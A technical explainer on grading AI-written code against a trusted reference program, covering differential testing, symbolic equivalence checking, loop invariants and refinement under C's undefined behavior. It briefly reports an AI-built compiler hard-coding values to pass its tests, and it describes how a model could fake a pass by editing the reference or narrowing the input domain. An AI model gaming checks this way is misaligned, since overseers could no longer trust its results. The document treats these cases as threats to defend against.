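# Using a trusted reference implementation as the specification for AI-written code

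## What it means to use a program as a specification

A specification states what a program must do, precisely enough to determine whether any given output is correct. It is usually a document or a set of logical formulas, but it can also be another program. When people already trust an older or simpler program for a task, they can call a new program correct if it behaves the same way. Compiler engineers have used this method since the late 1990s. It is now also useful for checking the work of language models, because they rewrite, speed up and translate existing code faster than people can review the results.

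### Why written specifications are scarce

Even a familiar task like sorting takes some care to specify. Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, replaces the vague word "sorted" with a condition: a list of integers l is in ascending order if l[i] ≤ l[j] for any two positions i < j. A program that ignores its input and returns a list of zeros meets that condition, so the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the elements of the input, each the same number of times. KeY's *Proving JDK’s Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct* (2017) specifies Java's quicksort for a tool that proves properties of Java programs. That specification includes both conditions and also forbids the method from changing anything in memory except the elements of the array.

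Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, wrote specifications of this kind for all 164 problems in HumanEval, a collection of short Python exercises used to test language models. The work took people with years of theorem-proving experience several person-weeks. Six language models, none newer than late 2025, then attempted the same problems, and the best scored 28%. That figure understates the models' ability, because a specification scored only if a model could also prove that it accepted the known correct outputs, and the experts' own specifications met that requirement on only 50 of the 164 problems. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports a weakness that matters more for grading. A model that derives a specification from a description and faulty code may produce one so weak,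 or so influenced by the fault, that the faulty code passes.

Proof used to be the larger part of the work. Kleppmann (2025) recounts in *Prediction* that verifying the 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That effort is falling fast. In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) used AI agents to prove 486 translated programs correct at an average cost of $3.05 each. The programs came from a collection that averaged 13 lines per program.

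*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that verifies software for clients, argues that if proofs become easy to produce, specifications become the bottleneck. It adds that outside a few areas such as compilers, cryptography and microkernels, there may be no precise and coherent specification to write. Galois spent several years formalizing the PDF document format, and the result matched neither the PDF readers that people use nor any agreed idea of what those readers should do. The essay also observes that an old system in daily use often serves as its own specification, so any change to it counts as a deviation.

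### Reference and candidate

The trusted program is the *reference*; the new program under examination is the *candidate*. A slow but obvious sort can serve as the reference for a fast one:

```python
def slow_sort(items):
    rest, out = list(items), []
    while rest:
        smallest = min(rest)
        rest.remove(smallest)
        out.append(smallest)
    return out
```

The function repeatedly moves the smallest remaining element to the end of the output. Anyone who reads Python can see that it sorts. It needs about half a trillion comparisons to sort a million elements, where a good algorithm needs about 20 million, but it only has to define what the fast version must return. De Moura (2026), who created the proof assistant Lean, recommends this approach for AI-written code in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* A person and a model write the simple program together,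 then the model writes an efficient one and proves the two equivalent.

A reference program gives a definite result on every input it handles, including cases such as empty lists and repeated elements, which someone writing a specification as formulas may forget. Running the program on a new input produces the expected result for that input. In most practical cases the reference already exists, such as a C program that is being translated into Rust or the original version of a function that a model has made faster.

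This completeness has a drawback, because the reference also fixes details that may not matter. The written conditions for a sort don't specify the order of two customer records with the same surname. The slow sort keeps them in their original order, so a candidate that swaps them would satisfy the written conditions but differ from the reference. Whoever sets up the comparison has to decide whether that difference counts. They do this by defining the *observable behavior*, meaning the return values, printed output, final memory contents or crashes to be compared. For the sort, this includes the returned list and any crash, but not running time, because the purpose of replacing the slow sort is to change it.

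Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, considered which behavior to compare when checking the GNU C compiler, GCC. Requiring the same sequence of memory operations would forbid legitimate optimizations, while requiring only memory safety would let subtle errors through. Necula chose to compare function calls and returns. Two runs agree if they make the same calls in the same order, with the same arguments and memory contents at each call, and return the same value with the same final memory contents.

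The second decision is the *input domain*, the set of inputs on which the two programs must agree. For the sort, it might be all lists of integers. If the domain is too wide, some of the differences found will be meaningless. When Kim and colleagues ran VERT, an earlier checker of C-to-Rust translations, 65 of the differences it reported came from invalid inputs, such as an array paired with the wrong length. Inputs that trigger undefined behavior, an operation the language gives no meaning to, need separate rules.

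A *counterexample* is an input in the domain on which the two programs differ. TimSort, the sort for objects in Java's standard library, once had one. It finds stretches of the array that are already in order, keeps their lengths on a stack and merges them. The stack had at most 40 places, a limit based on an assumption about the lengths that merging did not always preserve. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections*, found the flaw while trying to prove the method correct, and constructed an array of 67,108,864 elements that needs 41 places. TimSort crashed on that array, whereas the slow sort would return a sorted list, given enough time. Maintainers had already responded to an earlier report of the flaw by enlarging the stack for mid-sized arrays and marking the bug as fixed. The second report, OpenJDK's *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException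 on worst case long arrays*, includes a program that builds the array entirely from zeros and ones.

### From passing tests to proof

Agreement with a reference comes in degrees. The table sets out four criteria, from weakest to strongest, with the sort as the example.

| Criterion | Lists it covers | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the reference's tests | The few that somebody wrote down | A fault on any list nobody thought of |
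| Agreement on generated inputs | The thousands or millions that a generator produced | A fault on rare or very long lists |
| Agreement proved up to a bound | Every list of, say, up to 14 elements | A fault that begins at the 15th element |
| Agreement proved for all inputs | Every list in the input domain | Only what lies outside the domain or the observable behavior |

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured the gap between the first two criteria. They had six language models, which are now old, rewrite Python programs to be faster or simpler, and compared each rewrite with its original on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Of the 933 rewrites found to differ from the original, 202 (22%) passed every test that came with the problem. Having more tests made little difference, as the share missed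 was about the same in a collection averaging 21 tests per problem as in one averaging 3.

*Differential testing* runs both programs on the same generated inputs and compares their outputs. McKeeman developed it for C compilers at the computer maker Digital and described it in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998). Nobody knows in advance the right result for a randomly generated input, so a second program supplies a result to compare against. McKeeman compared several compilers, any of which might be wrong, whereas with a trusted reference, any disagreement is presumed to be the candidate's fault. The quality of the generator matters as much as the number of tests. Random characters test little of a compiler beyond the code that rejects bad input, so McKeeman graded test inputs in seven levels, up to valid programs that resemble real ones.

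Testing can establish the strongest criterion, agreement on all inputs, only when there are few enough inputs to try them all. A function of one 32-bit argument has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a computer testing a billion per second can finish in under five seconds. A function of two 64-bit arguments has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38, which would take the same computer about 10^22 years.

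Random testing usually catches common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If the candidate is wrong on a fraction p of the inputs, then n independent random tests all miss the fault with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/1000 and n = 2,000, that is 13.5%. If the candidate fails only when one 64-bit argument has one particular value, then p = 2^−64, and a billion random tests have about one chance in 18 billion of catching the fault. Such a narrow fault may not be accidental. De Moura argues that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed testing strategy, and reports that a C compiler written by AI agents hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite.

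A proof covers all inputs at once instead of sampling them. A *bounded check* does this only for executions up to a fixed size; VERT, for instance, followed each loop for at most 14 iterations. A bounded check can therefore miss differences that appear only on large inputs, as in one translation that Kim and colleagues examined. The C program stores a string's length in a 32-bit integer, so for a string of length 2^32 + 3, which fills four gigabytes, the length wraps around to 3 and the program processes three characters. The Rust version walks through the whole string, runs past the end of its array and halts with an error. VERT's random tests and bounded check found no valid counterexample, but the attempt at a full proof did. A user who will never see strings that long can exclude them from the input domain, which removes this difference.

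The table orders the criteria by how much they cover, but the middle ones overlap. For example, a random test on a list of a thousand elements can expose a fault that a proof limited to 14 iterations misses. Only a proof of agreement on all inputs covers everything the other criteria do.

If the candidate and reference compile to the same instructions, they behave the same and need no further check. But programs with different machine code can also behave the same. A fast sort and a slow one, for example, share almost no instructions and can still return the same lists. A grader that required identical machine code would reject every optimization.

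### Checking the output instead of trusting the writer

The practice of proving agreement one program at a time comes from compilers. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each translation a compiler produces, rather than proving once that the compiler translates every program correctly. They argued that a proof for the whole compiler is extremely complex and that every revision, however minor, requires a new one, which tends to discourage changes to the design. In their method, an analyzer takes the source program and its translation and produces either a proof that the translation implements the source or a counterexample. A second program, simple enough to verify almost by reading it, then checks the proof. Their example was a translator to C from SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continuously to inputs.

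Necula applied translation validation to GCC, a compiler in everyday use. The tool compared GCC's internal form of a program before and after each optimization step, on inputs as large as the Linux kernel and GCC itself. It needed no test cases and no help from the compiler. It slowed compilation by a factor of four, and for some optimizations it raised false alarms in about 10% of the functions.

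Neither tool depended on how the translation was produced, so the approach suits language models. Nobody can prove in advance that a language model will always write correct code, but checking each output makes such a proof unnecessary. The model's own assurance that its code is correct is a poor substitute for the check. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, gave five recent models 200 pairs of equivalent programs. Every model reached the right verdict on at least 66% of the tasks. When the models had to write machine-checkable proofs without feedback, the share that passed ranged from 36% to 94%. The models also accepted 27 of 411 intermediate claims that an automatic solver refuted.

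The model can even write the proof, so long as something else checks it. In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026), a language model tries in parallel to prove a compiler's change correct and to refute it. The proof assistant Lean checks every attempt, and if none succeeds in the allotted time, the change remains unresolved. Kim and colleagues use another proof assistant, Rocq, in the same role. A bad argument from the model fails the check and wastes only time and money. They still have to trust the core of Rocq, their mathematical model of the language that both the C and Rust compilers translate into, their descriptions of 103 library functions and built-in operations, and the C program that serves as the reference.

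## How a checker compares two programs

To prove that two programs agree, a checker runs them on symbols instead of numbers, turns the results into a logical formula, and searches for an input on which the outputs differ. If no such input exists, the programs are equivalent.

### Asking whether the outputs can differ

Both of these Java functions should return the larger of two integers. The candidate compares them by subtraction, a common shortcut:

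```java
int reference(int a, int b) { if (a > b)     return a; else return b; }
int candidate(int a, int b) { if (a - b > 0) return a; else return b; }
```

The checker first gives both functions the same two symbols, a and b, which stand for any pair of integers. It then uses *symbolic execution*: at each branch it follows both sides and records the condition that leads down each one. Each function has two paths, so each becomes a formula with two alternatives, where r and c are the returned values:

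- reference: (a > b and r = a) or (a ≤ b and r = b)
- candidate: (a − b > 0 and c = a) or (a − b ≤ 0 and c = b)

*Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis* (2026) calls such a formula a program's symbolic summary. The checker joins the two summaries with "and", adds the condition r ≠ c, and passes the result to an *SMT solver*, a program such as Z3 or cvc5 that decides whether some choice of values makes a formula true.

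The solver finds a solution, for example a = 2,000,000,000 and b = −2,000,000,000. Their difference is 4,000,000,000, which doesn't fit in a 32-bit Java integer and wraps around to −294,967,296, so the candidate returns b, the smaller number. Every solution of the query is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm that the two functions disagree by running them on it. If the candidate tested `a >= b` instead, the query would have no solution, which would prove that the functions agree on all 2^64 pairs of inputs. They would take different branches only when a = b, and then they would return the same value.

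The formula has to use the machine's arithmetic. For ordinary integers, a − b > 0 holds exactly when a > b, so a checker that ignored wraparound would have passed the faulty candidate. Solvers can avoid this mistake by treating each number as a string of 32 bits.

The input domain and the observable behavior also become parts of the formula. In *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a solver to search for a valid input that follows a given path and makes the two programs' outcomes differ. An outcome includes the return value, any exception and any change to the input objects. In one case, ten model-written solutions to a contest problem all passed the public examples. The problem allowed lists of 1 to 13 integers between −9 and 9, and the solver found that one program returned 0 and another returned 1 on the list [0, 0, −1].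 Cho and colleagues had no reference, so they compared the candidates with each other and chose one from the largest group that agreed, a method that doesn't catch a mistake shared by most of the candidates.

The query can find faults that testing misses. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for Rust programs developed at Amazon. One function in Amazon's networking code calculates how much data fits into a packet. Differential testing against a reference model found no fault in 16,777,216 runs, but Kani found a failure in 20 seconds. The failure was near the point where the encoding of a length grows from one byte to two, a small region that the test generator had no way to target. The method also works on complete small programs. *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) used it to prove 109 of 115 Linux kernel extensions equivalent to their Rust translations.

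The main difficulty is the number of paths. A program with 30 independent branches has 2^30 paths, more than a billion. Kani avoids listing them by building one formula that includes, for each assignment, the condition under which it happens. The solver may still be unable to solve that formula in the time available.

### What unrolling a loop misses

A loop can run any number of times, so a checker that follows every path through it may never finish. Checkers usually *unroll* the loop, replacing it with k copies of its body, each guarded by a test of the loop condition. The result has no loops, and the query works as before. Alive2, a checker for compiler optimizations, treats loops this way.

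Unrolling therefore gives a bounded check, and a fault can lie beyond the last copy. In the next example, all numbers are unsigned 32-bit integers. The reference adds up the numbers from 1 to n, and the candidate uses the formula taught in school:

```c
unsigned reference(unsigned n) {
    unsigned sum = 0, i = 0;
    while (i < n) { i = i + 1; sum = sum + i; }
    return sum;
}
unsigned candidate(unsigned n) { return n * (n + 1) / 2; }
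```

With 14 copies of the loop body, the checker covers every n up to 14 and reports agreement. The functions agree up to n = 65,535, but at n = 65,536 the product n × (n + 1) is 4,295,032,832, which is too large for 32 bits and wraps around to 65,536. The candidate halves that and returns 32,768, while the loop returns 2,147,516,416. The checker would need 65,536 copies of the body to reach this input by unrolling.

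An obvious fix is to halve whichever of n and n + 1 is even, then multiply. This version is correct on every input except the largest, n = 4,294,967,295. For that input, n + 1 wraps around to 0, so the candidate returns 0, while the loop returns 2,147,483,648. Random tests would almost certainly miss this input, and unrolling the loop far enough to reach it would require more than four billion copies of the loop body.

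Bounded checkers differ in how they treat runs that need more than k iterations. Some discard those runs, so they can report "no difference found" without having examined n = 15. Kani instead adds a condition that the loop must have finished after the last copy. If some input violates this condition, Kani warns that the bound was too small. If there is no warning, the bounded check has covered every run and amounts to a full proof.

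Unrolling a loop completely often takes too long. Delmas and colleagues tried it on Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which takes at most 93 iterations on 64-bit numbers. They set the bound to 94, and the check hadn't finished after an hour. They then gave Kani a *loop invariant*, a condition that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each iteration. Their invariant was that the current pair of numbers has the same common divisors as the original pair. Kani verified it in 0.54 seconds, since it had to examine only one arbitrary iteration. The solver couldn't prove from the invariant that the result divides both inputs, so the check guaranteed only that the result is positive.

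### Relating two loops at every step

An invariant can also relate the variables of one program to those of another. The checker advances both programs together and shows that each pair of steps preserves the relation. This is mathematical induction over the steps of the two runs, so it covers runs of any length.

The following candidate replaces a multiplication in the reference with a cheaper addition, as optimizing compilers often do:

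```c
// reference                  // candidate
s = 0; i = 0;                 t = 0; j = 0; p = 0;
while (i < n) {               while (j < n) {
    s = s + 12 * i;               t = t + p;
    i = i + 1;                    p = p + 12;
}                                 j = j + 1;
return s;                     }
                              return t;
```

The relation is i = j, s = t and p = 12 × i. The proof has three parts:

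1. **Start.** All five variables are 0, so the relation holds before the first iteration.
2. **Step.** Suppose the relation holds and i < n. Since j = i, the candidate also enters its loop. The reference adds 12 × i to s, and the candidate adds p, the same number, to t, so s and t remain equal. The new value of p is 12 × i + 12, which is 12 × (i + 1), and both counters go up by one. The relation holds again.
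3. **Exit.** Since i = j, both loops stop after the same iteration. At that point s = t, so the programs return the same value.

The argument holds for every n, even when the arithmetic wraps around. An SMT solver can check each part with a query that contains no loop.

Finding the relation is the difficult part. Without the condition p = 12 × i, the step would fail, because the solver could start from i = j = 0 and p = 7, and the two sums would then differ. In a real run, p is never 7 when i is 0, so this failure shows only that the relation was too weak and isn't a counterexample.

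A failed step can also reveal a real fault. For the sum from 1 to n, the natural relation is that the running total equals i × (i + 1) / 2 after i iterations. The step fails at i = 65,535, a state the loop does reach, and the next iteration gives the earlier counterexample. The query contains one copy of the loop body, whereas unrolling needed 65,536.

Rules for proofs of this kind make up *relational Hoare logic*. In ordinary Hoare logic, a claim about a program has the form "if P holds before it runs, Q holds after". The relational version makes such claims about two programs, so P and Q are relations between their states. *Thirty-seven years of relational Hoare logic* (Naumann, 2020) traces many of the rules to a little-known 1983 paper by Nissim Francez and the name to a 2004 paper by Nick Benton. The rule for loops has the same form as the proof above. If the relation guarantees that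 both loop conditions agree, and one iteration of each body preserves it, then it still holds when both loops end.

Many versions of the logic, including the one Naumann focuses on, apply only to runs that finish. In these versions, a candidate that never finishes counts as equivalent to every program, so a grader must also require that the candidate finishes whenever the reference does.

A checker can also merge the two programs into a single *product program* and pass it to an ordinary verification tool, which avoids the need for special rules. The simplest product runs the reference and then the candidate, but *KestRel* (Dickerson, Mukherjee and Delaware, 2024) shows why this often fails. In its example, two loops schedule bonus payments through an outside service, and the second saves time by calculating part of the bonus once, in advance. If the loops run one after the other, the tool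 needs a full description of what each does to the list of payments, including a detailed specification of the service. If they run side by side, the tool needs only the assumption that the same call with the same arguments has the same result, so checking the candidate against the reference doesn't require anyone to specify what the service does.

The two loops can take different numbers of iterations. In another of their examples, one loop takes two iterations to do what the other does in one, so the product pairs each iteration of the second loop with two of the first. The KestRel tool searches for a suitable pairing by running possible products on sample inputs and favoring those in which both loops finish together.

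Pairing steps helps most when the programs have a similar structure, as a function and its optimized version often do. But a slow sort and a fast one have few corresponding steps. Proving them equivalent would probably require showing that each returns the elements in order, which means writing the specification that the reference was supposed to replace.

### Why a right verdict is weaker than a checked proof

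A language model can also read two programs and say whether they are equivalent. In a November 2026 study of equivalence proofs, Wang and colleagues show how such a verdict can be right while the reasoning behind it is wrong. Their example comes from a program that draws the Mandelbrot set. For each pixel in a row, the program starts two numbers, x and y, at zero and updates them repeatedly until they grow too large or it reaches a limit. It then adds the number of updates to a total. The original program resets x and y to zero at the end of each pixel if another follows, while the optimized version resets them at the start of the next pixel.

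The two versions are equivalent, and GPT-6.1-Sol and Opus-5.5 each answered correctly all three times. But one Opus-5.5 answer wrongly stated that x and y each have the same value in both programs whenever the outer loop begins an iteration. In a run with two pixels and at most three updates per pixel, the second iteration begins with x = 0 in the original and x = 5 in the optimized version, which has not yet reset x. One GPT-6.1-Sol answer did not make this error, but it left out what holds between the two resets, which its argument needed.

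The correct relation has three cases. Before the first pixel, x and y are zero in both programs. Between pixels, they are guaranteed to be zero only in the original. After the last pixel, they are equal in both. When Opus-5.5 had to write its argument as a formal proof, it supplied this relation, and the checker accepted it. The check fails if the earlier claim is used instead.

The false step did no harm here because nothing reads x between the resets. But if both versions also stopped drawing the row when x was above 4 at the start of an iteration, then in the same run the original would go on to the second pixel and the optimized version would stop. Their totals would differ, but someone who relied on the claim that x is always equal would still call the programs equivalent.

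Wang and colleagues designed a proof format, based on relational Hoare logic, to measure how often models can supply a valid argument. The model divides the two programs into matching fragments and states what relation holds before and after each pair. A checker tests every claim and whether the relation after one pair implies the relation required before the next. The model may leave a claim unproved as an explicit assumption, which the solver cvc5 then checks.

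The 200 pairs came from two small languages invented for the study, 100 from each. One replaces familiar operators such as + with unusual symbols. The other also reverses the meaning of conditions, so a loop continues while its condition is false. The table combines the results for both languages. Its last column gives the share of program statements that the accepted proofs covered only by assumption.

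| Model | Right verdict | First proof accepted | Covered by assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100% | 94% | 16% |
| Opus-5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | 94% |

A model's accuracy at verdicts did not reliably predict its success at proofs. Qwen3.8-27B was second-best at verdicts and last at proofs, and in 377 of the 1,000 attempts a model gave the right verdict but no acceptable proof. With reversed conditions, GPT-6-Luna's acceptance rate fell to 36%. The verdict scores also overstate the models' ability, because all 200 pairs were equivalent and a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%.

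In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025) created pairs of differing programs by making small changes to identical ones, such as reversing an if condition without swapping its branches. The models they tested, which are now old, were almost always right about the identical programs but much less accurate after the changes.

When Wang and colleagues told the models which steps the checker had rejected and let them revise, overall acceptance rose from 56.4% to almost 80%. Opus-5.5 improved from 54.5% to 97.5%. Some of its early failures had little to do with reasoning, as 58 of its 200 first answers were malformed.

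An accepted proof is only as strong as the checks on its assumptions. The solver usually checked these in 16-bit arithmetic with loops unrolled 10 to 80 times. For some assumptions it couldn't decide this way, it tested only inputs between −7 and 7. Of Qwen3.8-27B's 80 accepted first proofs, 50 relied on assumptions for every statement, as did 38 of GPT-6-Luna's 81. Where those assumptions contain loops, the proof may be only a bounded check, which could miss a fault like the one at n = 65,536. GPT-6.1-Sol proved a relation for at least one loop in 77% of its accepted first proofs, compared with about 17% for GPT-6-Luna and Qwen3.8-27B. A grader that accepts proofs from models therefore needs to record which parts the model proved and which it assumed.

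## Refinement when the reference is undefined on some inputs

The checks so far assume that the reference has one definite result for every input, but a C program may not. A program that performs certain operations, such as dividing by zero, writing past the end of an array, or adding two signed integers whose sum is too large for their type, has *undefined behavior*, which means the C standard imposes no requirements on what happens next. The standard does guarantee that unsigned integers wrap around, according to GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow*, so the earlier example that summed the numbers from 1 to n had a definite result for every n.

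In *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, Svoboda uses an array `a` of five elements and the assignment `a[x] = 0` to explain why C leaves some behavior undefined. To define what happens when x is 42, the language would have to require a test of x before each access, which would slow programs down. Instead, C relies on the programmer to keep x between 0 and 4 and lets the compiler assume that they have. The C23 standard lists 221 cases of undefined behavior. Uecker (2026) reports in *Ghosts and Demons* that by August 2026 the committee had voted to remove 45 of them from the next version. Signed overflow is still on the list, but there is a proposal to make it stop the program.

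Strict equivalence doesn't work for inputs on which the reference is undefined, because there is no single behavior to match. The compiled reference will do something, but what it does can change with the compiler or the optimization level. A strict check could therefore report a difference between two copies of the same C program compiled with different settings.

### Refinement as set inclusion

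The solution is to compare sets of behaviors. Let B(P, i) be the set of all behaviors that program P may have on input i. The candidate *refines* the reference if, for every input i in the domain,

B(candidate, i) ⊆ B(reference, i).

If both programs have exactly one behavior on every input, refinement is ordinary equivalence. If the reference is undefined on an input i, its set contains every possible behavior, so the candidate may do anything there. *A Validated Semantics for LLVM IR* (Lee, 2021) defines correct compilation this way.

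The following C functions show the effect. A comparison in C gives 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false:

```c
int reference(int x) { return x + 1 > x; }
int candidate(int x) { return 1; }
```

The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647. For every smaller x, x + 1 fits and both functions return 1. At the largest x, a typical processor wraps x + 1 around to −2,147,483,648, so a literal translation of the reference returns 0. A strict check would report this as a counterexample. The table shows the sets of behaviors under C's rules and under the rules of a language such as Java, where signed integers wrap around by definition.

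| Input x | Reference, C rules | Reference, wraparound rules | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2,147,483,647 | {1} | {1} | {1} |
| 2,147,483,647 | Every behavior | {0} | {1} |

Under C's rules, replacing the comparison with `return 1` is a valid refinement, because the candidate's set of possible results is always contained in the reference's. Under wraparound rules, the same candidate fails at x = 2,147,483,647, where its set is {1} and the reference's is {0}.

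Refinement also depends on which program is the reference. If `return 1` is the reference and the C comparison is the candidate, the check fails because the candidate is undefined on an input where the reference allows only 1. Lopes and Regehr run a checker in both directions on another pair in *Alive2 Part 1*. One function divides x by y, and the other does the same but returns 8888 when y is 0. The second refines the first, since division by zero is undefined and any result is allowed there, but the first does not refine the second.

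The reference is therefore a program together with the rules for interpreting it, and a tool can change those rules by accident. Kim and colleagues' checker for C-to-Rust translations compiles both programs to LLVM IR and compares the results. Kim and colleagues traced 20 of its 26 counterexamples to signed overflow in the C program. The C compiler had translated some additions into ones that wrap around on overflow, which C allows but does not require. This made the IR a stricter reference than the C source, so the checker rejected correct Rust translations.

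Reading the reference by C's rules can defeat its author's intent. Svoboda describes a common mistake in which programmers write `if (x + 1 > x) x++;` to avoid overflow. The test can be false only if the addition has already overflowed, so many compilers delete it. A candidate that omits the test is also a valid refinement, and a grader would pass it even though the reference's author wanted the protection.

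### Why compilers postpone undefined behavior

Compilers often want to perform an operation earlier than the source program does. In this function, adapted from *Pointers Are Complicated II* (2020), the sum i + j is the same in every iteration:

```c
int sum_up(int i, int j, unsigned n) {
    int result = 0;
    while (n > 0) { result += i + j; n -= 1; }
    return result;
}
```

Calculating i + j once, before the loop, would save time. But the call `sum_up(2147483647, 1, 0)` never enters the loop, so the original version never performs the addition and returns 0. After the change, the same call performs the addition first and overflows. If overflow immediately made the whole program undefined, the new version would allow any behavior on this call where the original allowed only 0, so the optimization would be invalid.

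LLVM IR solves this problem with *deferred* undefined behavior. When an addition marked as non-wrapping overflows, it returns a special value called *poison*. Most calculations that use poison also return poison. The program becomes undefined only if poison reaches an operation that needs an actual value, for example as a branch condition or a divisor. In the call above, the early addition returns poison, but nothing uses it and the function still returns 0. LLVM reserves *immediate* undefined behavior for operations that trap on common processors, such as division by zero.

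A second special value, *undef*, stands for an arbitrary value of the right type. It is too weak to justify the earlier example. If x + 1 became undef at x = 2,147,483,647, the comparison could be true only if some 32-bit integer were greater than 2,147,483,647. None is, so the comparison could only return 0, and `return 1` would be wrong. With poison, the comparison returns poison, which any value refines. Lee uses this argument to show why compilers need poison to simplify a + b > a to b > 0.

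Undef can also have a different value each time the program uses it. If y is undef, y + y may add 0 and 1 and give an odd number, while 2 × y is always even. A compiler may therefore replace y + y with 2 × y but not the reverse. The *freeze* instruction replaces undef with one arbitrary value that stays the same for every use. A checker must also consider the special values as inputs, so a 32-bit argument has 2^32 + 2 possible values (*Alive2 Part 3*).

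LLVM's manual on undefined behavior arranges these cases in order, from the most permissive to the least:

| In the reference | Meaning | What the candidate may have instead |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate undefined behavior | No requirements | Anything |
| Poison | An invalid result, such as an overflowed sum | Any value of the type, including undef |
| Undef | Any value, possibly different at each use | A frozen or ordinary value |
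| Frozen value | One arbitrary value, the same at each use | An ordinary value |
| Ordinary value | That value | Only the same value |

These rules confuse even compiler developers, and LLVM is phasing out undef. *Towards Removing Undef Values from LLVM IR* (Lobo, McIver and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers removed 302 uses of undef (58% of those in LLVM's code) between versions 10 and 21. Most of the remaining uses represent uninitialized memory, for which the paper proposes using poison and a new instruction that freezes data as it loads. The paper also identifies 136 incorrect optimizations in LLVM's test suite, 25 of which would be correct if undef didn't exist.

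### Several behaviors, or none

A reference can also allow several behaviors on an input without allowing every behavior. In Lee's example, one thread prints 1 and another prints 2, and the language doesn't specify which goes first. The reference allows both orders, so a candidate that always prints 1 first refines it. If the two programs swapped roles, refinement would fail because the candidate could print 2 first, which the reference would not allow. A tester who compares one run of each program may see different orders and report a false alarm. The tester should instead check whether the reference could have produced the candidate's output.

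This lets a grader ignore details that don't matter. If the order of customers with the same surname is unimportant, the reference sort can allow any order for them, and every correct sort will refine it.

The same freedom causes trouble when randomness is the purpose of the program. Suppose the reference creates a password by choosing freely among a million possibilities. A candidate that always returns the same password refines the reference, because that password is one of the million. To prevent this, the grader can treat the random numbers as an input to both programs and require matching results for each value.

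Running forever must also count as a behavior. If the sets of behaviors contain only finished runs, a candidate that never finishes has an empty set. The empty set is a subset of every set, so that candidate would refine any reference, as in some versions of relational Hoare logic. Lee notes that a loop that runs forever without any observable event is undefined in C and C++ but allowed in Rust. If a C reference hangs in this way, the candidate may do anything, but if a Rust reference does, the candidate must hang too.

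Another choice is whether a candidate must reproduce the reference's output from before undefined behavior. Suppose the reference prints a warning and then divides by zero. Svoboda cites a C23 note under which the warning must still appear. LLVM's rules let undefined behavior "time travel", so an optimizer may delete the warning if the division is certain to follow. Kim and colleagues' definition is closer to C23's, since it allows any behavior from the undefined operation onward but requires earlier events to match. A grader that uses LLVM's rule could pass a candidate that never prints the warning.

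### Passes that establish nothing

Refinement is a risky grading rule because the candidate's obligations shrink as the reference gets worse. This C function is meant to add up the elements of an array, but its author forgot to set the sum to zero:

```c
int total(const int *a, int n) {
    int sum;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) sum += a[i];
    return sum;
}
```

The function reads `sum` before giving it a value, so its behavior is undefined on every input, even when n is 0. It may still pass all its tests and seem trustworthy on a machine where that memory happens to contain zero. Yet every program refines it, so a checker that applies the definition correctly will accept a program that returns 42 or one that erases the disk. We call such a pass *empty* because it gives no evidence about the candidate.

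Empty passes occur in practice. LLVM's manual warns developers about tests that use poison as a placeholder divisor when the divisor doesn't matter to the optimization. The original code is then undefined on every input, so any replacement would pass, and a tool such as Alive2 can't use the test to validate the optimization. The manual recommends passing the divisor as an extra argument so that the division is defined for some inputs.

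An empty input domain has the same effect. If someone specifies that the input must be a non-empty list of positive numbers that add up to zero, no list qualifies, so every candidate counts as agreeing with the reference. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) therefore checks for conditions that can never be true before comparing the programs.

Many passes are only partly empty. The comparison x + 1 > x is undefined on one input out of about 4.3 billion, so a pass still covers almost every input. Another reference might be defined only for arrays of fewer than 100 elements, and the checker would report the same success. A language model could also produce an empty pass by editing the reference or narrowing the domain, so it should have no write access to either. Kim and colleagues let their proof-writing agent change only its own proof files and forbid it to weaken the final theorem.

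### What a grader has to add

The simplest protection is to declare the input domain and confirm that the reference is defined on all of it. For x + 1 > x, the domain would be every x below 2,147,483,647. Kim and colleagues offer a short list of restrictions, such as requiring an integer to be nonzero or a list to be nonempty, and they chose the restrictions for each of their 519 programs by hand.

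An SMT solver can then look for an input in the domain on which the reference is undefined. If the solver proves that none exists, a passing refinement check covers every input in the domain, and for programs with one behavior per input, refinement is the same as equivalence. If it finds one, someone has to correct the reference, narrow the domain or decide what the candidate should do on that input. If the solver times out, or finds none in a bounded check, the reference could still be undefined on some inputs.

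A grader that relies on tests can compile the reference with a *sanitizer*, an option that adds run-time checks for undefined behavior. According to Uecker's list, existing sanitizers detect signed overflow, division by zero and some out-of-bounds array accesses, but detecting many other memory errors is difficult or takes a lot of computation. Checking for undefined behavior also helps screen counterexamples. Kim and colleagues' tool runs the C program on each counterexample their agent proposes and rejects it if the program reaches undefined behavior.

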